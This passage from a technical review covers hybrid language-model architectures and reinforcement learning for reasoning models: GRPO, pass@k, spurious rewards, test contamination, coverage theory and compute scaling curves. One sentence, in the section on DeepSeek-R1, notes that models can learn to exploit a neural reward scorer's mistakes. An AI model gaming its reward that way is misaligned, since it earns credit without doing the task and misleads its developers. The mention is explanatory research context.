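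Merrill and colleagues therefore allowed values of β up to 2 in Olmo Hybrid, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI. They report that Qwen 3.5 and Kimi Linear, an earlier Moonshot hybrid, lack this extension. If K3 also keeps β below 1, its recurrent layers probably save computation without adding the ability to track swaps.

Recurrent layers have the opposite weakness from attention. Their memory has a fixed size, so they cannot store an arbitrarily long text and retrieve any item from it. *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) tested this by letting hybrid models read a text and then erasing either the attention layers' record of it or the recurrent memory. The models could not look things up in the recurrent memory.

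Merrill and colleagues proved that a hybrid can solve problems that neither kind of layer can solve alone. In their example, a program has five variables, each holding a position in a long list. The program swaps the variables' values many times, then retrieves the list item at the position held by the first variable. A transformer probably cannot keep track of the swaps, and a recurrent network cannot store the list. A hybrid can use recurrent layers for the swaps and attention for the lookup, with the layers in either order. When the researchers trained all three types on this task, only the hybrid stayed accurate as the lists and the number of swaps grew.

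This result weakens the 2022 speculation that any equally parallel architecture would share the transformer's limits. Merrill, Sabharwal and colleagues now argue that architectures more powerful than the transformer can be essentially as parallel in practice.

Olmo 3 is similar to Olmo Hybrid but uses only attention, and both have about 7 billion parameters. Olmo Hybrid matched Olmo 3's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with 49 percent fewer training tokens, and matched its loss on web text with 35 percent fewer.

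It is less clear that the ability to track state caused this improvement. MMLU's multiple-choice questions have no obvious connection to shell games. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge this and offer a theoretical argument that greater expressive power can improve learning even on unrelated tasks. Their example of swapped variables would suggest an advantage in programming, but after pre-training the hybrid scored 17.1 on code, compared with 19.6 for Olmo 3. After a further stage of training, the hybrid was slightly ahead, at 32.9 to 32.1.

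## Theories of reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning

A transformer can solve harder problems by writing out intermediate steps, but the proofs of this do not explain how a model learns to write useful steps. Developers found a way to teach this before theorists did. They let a model attempt problems whose answers a program can check, then make its successful attempts more likely. This training method is the newest of the five major changes since 2012, and researchers have revised several findings about it within months.

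### Learning from checked answers

*DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025), DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model, describes a simple version of the method. The engineers started with a pre-trained language model and gave it no worked solutions to imitate. At each step of training, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. A program checked the answers by comparing final results in mathematics with the known ones and by running the model's code on test cases. The engineers did not use a second neural network to score the reasoning, because models can learn to exploit such a network's mistakes.

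The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each answer with the others to the same question. If answer i earns the reward r_i, its advantage is

A_i = (r_i − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose the model writes 8 answers and 2 are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), about 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25/0.433, about −0.58. The algorithm raises the probability of the tokens in the correct answers and lowers the probability of those in the wrong ones, in proportion to these advantages. Correct answers get a larger advantage when they are rarer. If only one of the 8 answers were correct, its advantage would be +2.65.

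If all 8 answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. This happens 92 percent of the time on a question that the model answers correctly once in a hundred attempts.

GRPO also limits how much the model changes. Clipping stops training from pushing a token's probability further once it has changed by more than a set fraction since the model generated the answers. A penalty discourages the model from drifting far from an earlier version of itself.

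After 10,400 training steps, the accuracy of DeepSeek's model on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Its answers became much longer, and it often checked and reconsidered its work, although nobody had shown it how. DeepSeek's engineers described these as reasoning patterns that emerged during training, but others soon questioned whether the patterns were new.

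### When a model generates its own training data

The generalization bounds and the original kernel theory assume a fixed source of training examples. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the answers it learns from, so the source changes with every update.

The feedback is also much sparser. In pre-training, the text always supplies the correct next token, even if the model gave it a probability of one in a million. In reinforcement learning, the model gets no information about what a correct answer looks like until it happens to write one.

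The supply of training questions is also limited. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, trained on about 53,000 mathematics problems and used more computation by going through the set more times. The observation that training loss is already test loss therefore does not apply, because it depends on seeing each example only once.

One older result needs none of these assumptions. If π(y) is the probability that the model writes answer y, its average reward is J = Σ π(y) r(y). Because ∇π(y) equals π(y) ∇log π(y), the gradient of this reward is

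∇J = average over the model's own answers of r(y) ∇log π(y)

Researchers were using the policy gradient by 1992. Engineers can estimate it by sampling answers, whatever the model's architecture. Subtracting the mean reward from each answer's reward leaves the average estimate unchanged, because the probabilities of all possible answers always add up to 1.

A model with only two possible answers shows what the formula implies. A single parameter s sets the probability p of the correct answer, with p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). The policy gradient is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50 percent but only 0.001 when p is 0.1 percent. Progress is slow at first, then fast, then slow again as p approaches 1. Reaching 50 percent takes about nine times as long when p starts at 0.1 percent as when it starts at 1 percent. GRPO's division by the standard deviation shortens the slow start but does not remove it.

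### New abilities or more reliable ones

In April 2025, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued that this training mostly makes existing abilities more reliable. They relied on a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one success is

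1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem 1 percent of the time will almost always fail on a single attempt, but it has a 92 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts. The choice of k, the number of attempts, can therefore change which of two models scores higher. Suppose a model solves one problem 10 percent of the time and another 2 percent of the time, and after training the rates are 90 percent and zero. Average accuracy on one attempt rises from 6 to 45 percent, while pass@256 falls from nearly 100 percent to 50.

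Yue and colleagues found this pattern in practice. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and image-based problems, using several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, and Meta's Llama 3.1. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the starting models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a starting model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts.

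Lucky guesses could produce such a result, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. In a set of grade-school problems, the starting model produced at least one solution with valid reasoning for 24 of the 25 problems it rarely solved. The researchers also measured the probability that the starting model assigned to the trained model's solutions. It was quite high, but they checked only two problems.

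Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written solutions, raised the success rate however many attempts the model was given. Yue and colleagues concluded that the reinforcement learning methods of the time did not extend a model's abilities beyond those of its starting version. They left open whether much longer training would change this.

The following month, ProRL, a paper by Mingjie Liu and colleagues, reported instead that prolonged training expands the range of problems a model can solve. According to Khatri and colleagues' summary, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained for about 2,000 steps on a mixture of reasoning tasks, found solution strategies that the starting model lacked. A survey, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), notes that the range of solvable problems kept growing on some difficult programming and unfamiliar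 tasks but leveled off on others.

The two results conflict less than their titles suggest. If a starting model already solves most of a benchmark's problems within 256 attempts, reinforcement learning can raise that score only a little but could lower it a lot. ProRL's clearest gains were on tasks where the starting model did badly.

### Random rewards and contaminated tests

In *Spurious Rewards* (June 2025), Shao, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that had little or nothing to do with correctness. They tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, where its accuracy before training was 49.4 percent.

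| What earned a reward | Gain in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The most common answer among 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Chance (half of all answers) | 21.4 |
| Putting the answer in a box | 13.8 |

Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the model must already have had whatever ability they brought out. Shao and colleagues identified part of that ability. Before training, the model wrote Python code in 65 percent of its answers, although it couldn't run the code. It was right 60.9 percent of the time when it wrote code and 28.0 percent when it didn't. After training, even with random rewards, it wrote code in over 90 percent of its answers. Simply making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy by 15 percentage points.

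The researchers attributed the effect of random rewards to clipping, which limits changes in a token's probability. Suppose the limit is 20 percent. A token with a probability of 0.9 can't reach that limit by rising, because its probability would have to be 1.08, so clipping never blocks an increase, though it can block a decrease. Random rewards therefore tend to make likely tokens more likely. When the researchers removed clipping, the consistent improvement disappeared.

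Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse with the same uninformative rewards. Many papers had tested new methods only on Qwen models. Shao and colleagues tried two of those methods on other model families, and the methods mostly failed there too.

One month later, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, offered a simpler explanation. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, and it reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6 percent of cases, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama 3.1. Both scored zero on a newer benchmark. Qwen had evidently seen many of the test problems in pre-training, so random rewards might only have helped it recall the answers. Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorized. Correct rewards steadily improved the model on these problems, random rewards made training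 unstable, and rewards for wrong answers quickly made the model worse.

Part of the reported gain may come from understated baseline scores rather than learning. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found that most had reported scores for the models before reinforcement learning that were well below the official or standardized ones. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the original model did when properly tested.

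Later work supported both memorization and clipping as explanations. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traced the gains to particular layers that switch Qwen2.5 from reasoning to recall, but it treated every question that the model newly answered correctly as leaked, which assumes part of the conclusion. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) used training data absent from Qwen's listed sources and found that random rewards with clipping mainly change how varied a model's answers are. In February 2026, Shao and colleagues revised their abstract to present clipping as the explanation and to warn that large gains from random rewards may not reflect any real improvement in capability.

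Contamination also weakens the evidence from Yue and colleagues, who used MATH-500 and AIME 2024. A starting model that has memorized an answer will probably produce it at least once in 256 attempts, which makes the range of problems it can solve look wider than it is. Their programming results are less vulnerable, because they include problems published as late as January 2025, after Qwen2.5 came out.

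### Coverage

Theorists had a name for what the starting model contributes before this dispute began. Coverage is the extent to which a model already gives good answers some probability. In March 2025, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, measured it with the coefficient

C = largest value of π*(y)/π₀(y) over all questions and answers

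where π₀ is the starting model and π* is the best model that training could reach, given the penalty for drifting away from the start. If π* writes a certain proof half the time and π₀ writes it once in a thousand attempts, the ratio is 500. C is roughly the number of answers a developer must sample before a good one turns up by chance.

Foster and colleagues proved that the number of samples any algorithm needs is at least about

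min{C, e^(R/β)}

where R is the largest possible reward and β is the strength of the penalty. The second term matters when the penalty is so strong that even the best model must stay close to the start. Good coverage is not necessary for learning from few rewards, since an algorithm that deliberately seeks out informative answers can manage with a modest number of checks. But finding those answers still takes at least this much computation.

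The proof assumes fixed features, which Foster and colleagues justify partly by the evidence that fine-tuning stays close to the lazy regime.

In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked where coverage comes from. They defined a model's coverage profile as the probability that an answer drawn from the pre-training data is at least N times as likely in the data as in the model. In a good profile, this probability is small, which means that the model can produce most such answers. They proved that a good profile is necessary and sufficient for success when a developer samples about N answers and keeps the best.

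The usual pre-training loss can be a poor guide to coverage. Suppose one answer in a thousand is of a rare kind, and a model trained on 500 examples never sees it. If the model copies the observed frequencies, it gives the rare kind a probability of zero, which makes its expected loss infinite, but it still covers 99.9 percent of answers. Chen and colleagues showed more generally that next-token prediction can achieve good coverage with less data than it needs for a low loss on whole answers. In one experiment, coverage got worse during training while the loss improved.

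This analysis assumes a fixed data source and independent examples, as generalization theory does, which is reasonable here because the assumptions apply to pre-training. An older kind of theory can therefore explain the pre-trained model that reinforcement learning starts from, though it can't describe the reinforcement learning itself.

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) tested the idea directly by rewarding models only for producing a particular quotation. Success depended strongly on how likely each model was to produce the quotation before training. An ordinary Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters almost never produced it beforehand and failed to learn it.

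Coverage also turns the dispute about new abilities into a question of degree. A model cannot learn from an answer whose probability is zero, but language models give every token at least a tiny probability. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random typing would eventually solve any problem. In practice, a developer can count an ability as new if the original model would be unlikely to show it in as many attempts as the developer can run.

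### The experiments of 2026

Several papers from 2026 looked at individual problems instead of benchmark averages. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked the problems that a starting model failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, but the model lost the ability to solve a growing number of others. The paper attributes these losses to continued training on problems the model could already solve. It describes the newly solved problems as ones the starting model could not solve at all. That claim is too strong, because a model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts on average has a 77 percent chance of failing 256 times in a row.

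*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) gives a rule for which problems a model loses the ability to solve through training. Training helps when the model's most common answer is correct, and hurts when the model sometimes gives the correct answer but gives a particular wrong answer more often.

Studies of the networks' internals have produced mixed evidence. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found 13 internal features whose link to reasoning was indistinguishable from zero early in training and clearly positive by the end. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (November 2026) concluded that training improves a model's output without reshaping how the model internally represents arithmetic errors. Both could be right, since training might build some features and leave others unchanged.

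Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, made the most thorough attempt to reconcile the findings. They trained Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3 on the same 48,000 mathematics problems and allowed up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The most common result matched that of Yue and colleagues: training raised single-attempt success but narrowed the range of problems the model could solve. But on BoxNet, a task that Qwen rarely solved before training, single-attempt success rose from 3.8 to 9.9 percent and success within 1,024 attempts rose from 34 to 51 percent. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training reversed the direction of the change on a programming benchmark. On AIME 2025, the two model families' results changed in opposite directions.

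The researchers also compared how Qwen solved 240 questions before and after training. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. But 12.7 percent of the trained model's answers used a strategy the starting model had not used in 16 attempts at the same question. This is weak evidence of new strategies, because a strategy the starting model uses 5 percent of the time has a 44 percent chance of not appearing in 16 attempts.

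Their theory separates choosing a strategy from carrying it out. If the penalty for drifting is small, training eventually removes the strategies that the training problems don't favor and keeps the model's original preferences among the rest:

new probability = old probability / total old probability of the surviving strategies

Suppose a model uses strategies A, B and C with probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent, and only B and C work on the training problems. Training changes the probabilities to 0, 75 and 25 percent. The model is now better at similar problems that only C can solve, but it can no longer solve those that need A.

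The same rule can let a model solve more problems without adding any new strategy. If a strategy starts with a probability of 0.05 percent, and all the strategies that survive training, including this one, start with a combined 1 percent, its probability rises to 5 percent. Its chance of appearing at least once in 1,024 attempts then rises from 40 percent to near certainty.

The theory shows that the narrowing and the widening could both come from the same process. It cannot show that training never creates a new strategy, because it assumes a fixed list of strategies. Like Foster's theory, it also assumes fixed features.

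### How results grow with computation

Pre-training loss falls roughly as a power law, but the share of correct answers cannot rise above 1. In October 2025, Khatri and colleagues proposed an S-shaped curve for it:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here C is the computation spent on reinforcement learning, R₀ is the starting success rate, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the computation needed for half of the total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B is 2, a run reaches 90 percent of its total gain at three times C_mid.

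Testing the curve took more than 400,000 hours of computing on graphics chips. For a model with 8 billion parameters, a fit to the first 50,000 hours of a run closely predicted the next 50,000. Such predictions let researchers compare methods without running each one to the end, which is useful because some methods that looked better early leveled off at lower performance.

In early tests, calculating the network's last layer with more precise numbers raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Longer answers, larger batches and a larger model also raised it. Other choices, such as how to normalize advantages, mostly changed how fast performance approached it. Since numerical precision alone could raise the ceiling this much, a plateau in one experiment is poor evidence of a limit on reinforcement learning in general.

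Others, including Meta in April 2026, have described the same kind of progress as a straight line against the logarithm of computation. Cheng and colleagues found the straight line and the S-curve almost indistinguishable over the range used for fitting. When they nearly doubled the computation, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on mathematics and programming leveled off, consistent with the S-curve. Forecasts were less reliable for programming and planning than for mathematics.

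Their theory of strategies explains why both curves fit. Training raises the probability of choosing a strategy that works, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again, as in the model with two answers. Either formula approximates a limited stretch of this rise well. The theory came a year after the S-curve and implies that a good fit does not prove that a ceiling exists.

### Which weights change

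Reinforcement learning seems to change a network's weights very little. In May 2025, *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) reported that it updates only a small part of a network, spread across all the layers. Training that part alone nearly reproduced the fully trained model. Two months later, *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) reported that in one run about 20 percent of the weights were consistently updated and 72 percent were effectively untouched.

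*The Path Not Taken* (2025) found that reinforcement learning updates tend to avoid the weights that most influence the network's calculations, whereas training on written examples targets them.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) disputes the idea of a subnetwork. It counted a weight as changed only if it had moved by at least 1 percent of the typical spread of the weights. In two runs, no weight moved that much.

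These results may not conflict, because the share of changed weights depends on the smallest change that counts. Rounding could also hide small changes. In bfloat16, a weight near 0.02 has to move by about 0.00006 before its stored value changes, and DeepSeek's learning rate was 0.000003. The evidence that the weights move little in total seems stronger than the evidence that only a subnetwork changes. Small total movement also makes it more plausible that features stay fixed, as they do in the theories of Foster and Cheng, though small changes to many weights can add up to a large change in what a network computes.

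### How quickly the findings changed

| Finding | First reported | Later evidence | Model families |
|---|---|---|---|
| The starting model must already give good answers some probability | March 2025 | Supported by an experiment in August 2026 | Proved for a simplified model, tested on Qwen |
| Training narrows the range of problems a model can solve | April 2025 | Longer training widened it on some tasks (May 2025), and the direction varies by task (October 2026) | Held on Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, mixed on Qwen3 and Gemma 3 |
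| Training changes only a small subnetwork | May 2025 | Disputed in November 2026 | Hard to compare, because the thresholds differ |
| Random rewards improve mathematics | June 2025 | Traced to contaminated tests in July 2025, and reworded in February 2026 | Held on Qwen2.5, failed on Llama 3 and OLMo 2 |
| Success follows an S-curve as computation grows | October 2025 | A straight line fits about as well over a limited range (October 2026) | Held on Llama 4 Scout, mixed on Qwen3 |

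Changes in model design caused few of these revisions. Other researchers challenged the claim about random rewards after a month, using the same Qwen model. The problems were leaked test questions, badly measured starting scores and too much reliance on one model family. In 2017, Rahimi and Recht had asked for controlled experiments to prevent such mistakes.

The speed of change matters more for the scale of training. Khatri and colleagues report that OpenAI used more than ten times as much computation for reinforcement learning on o3 as on its predecessor, o1. DeepSeek used about 100,000 chip-hours for the reinforcement learning described in its January 2025 report, while ProRL's training took 16,000. Much of the published evidence on whether this training creates new abilities therefore comes from runs far smaller than those that produced the leading models of the time.
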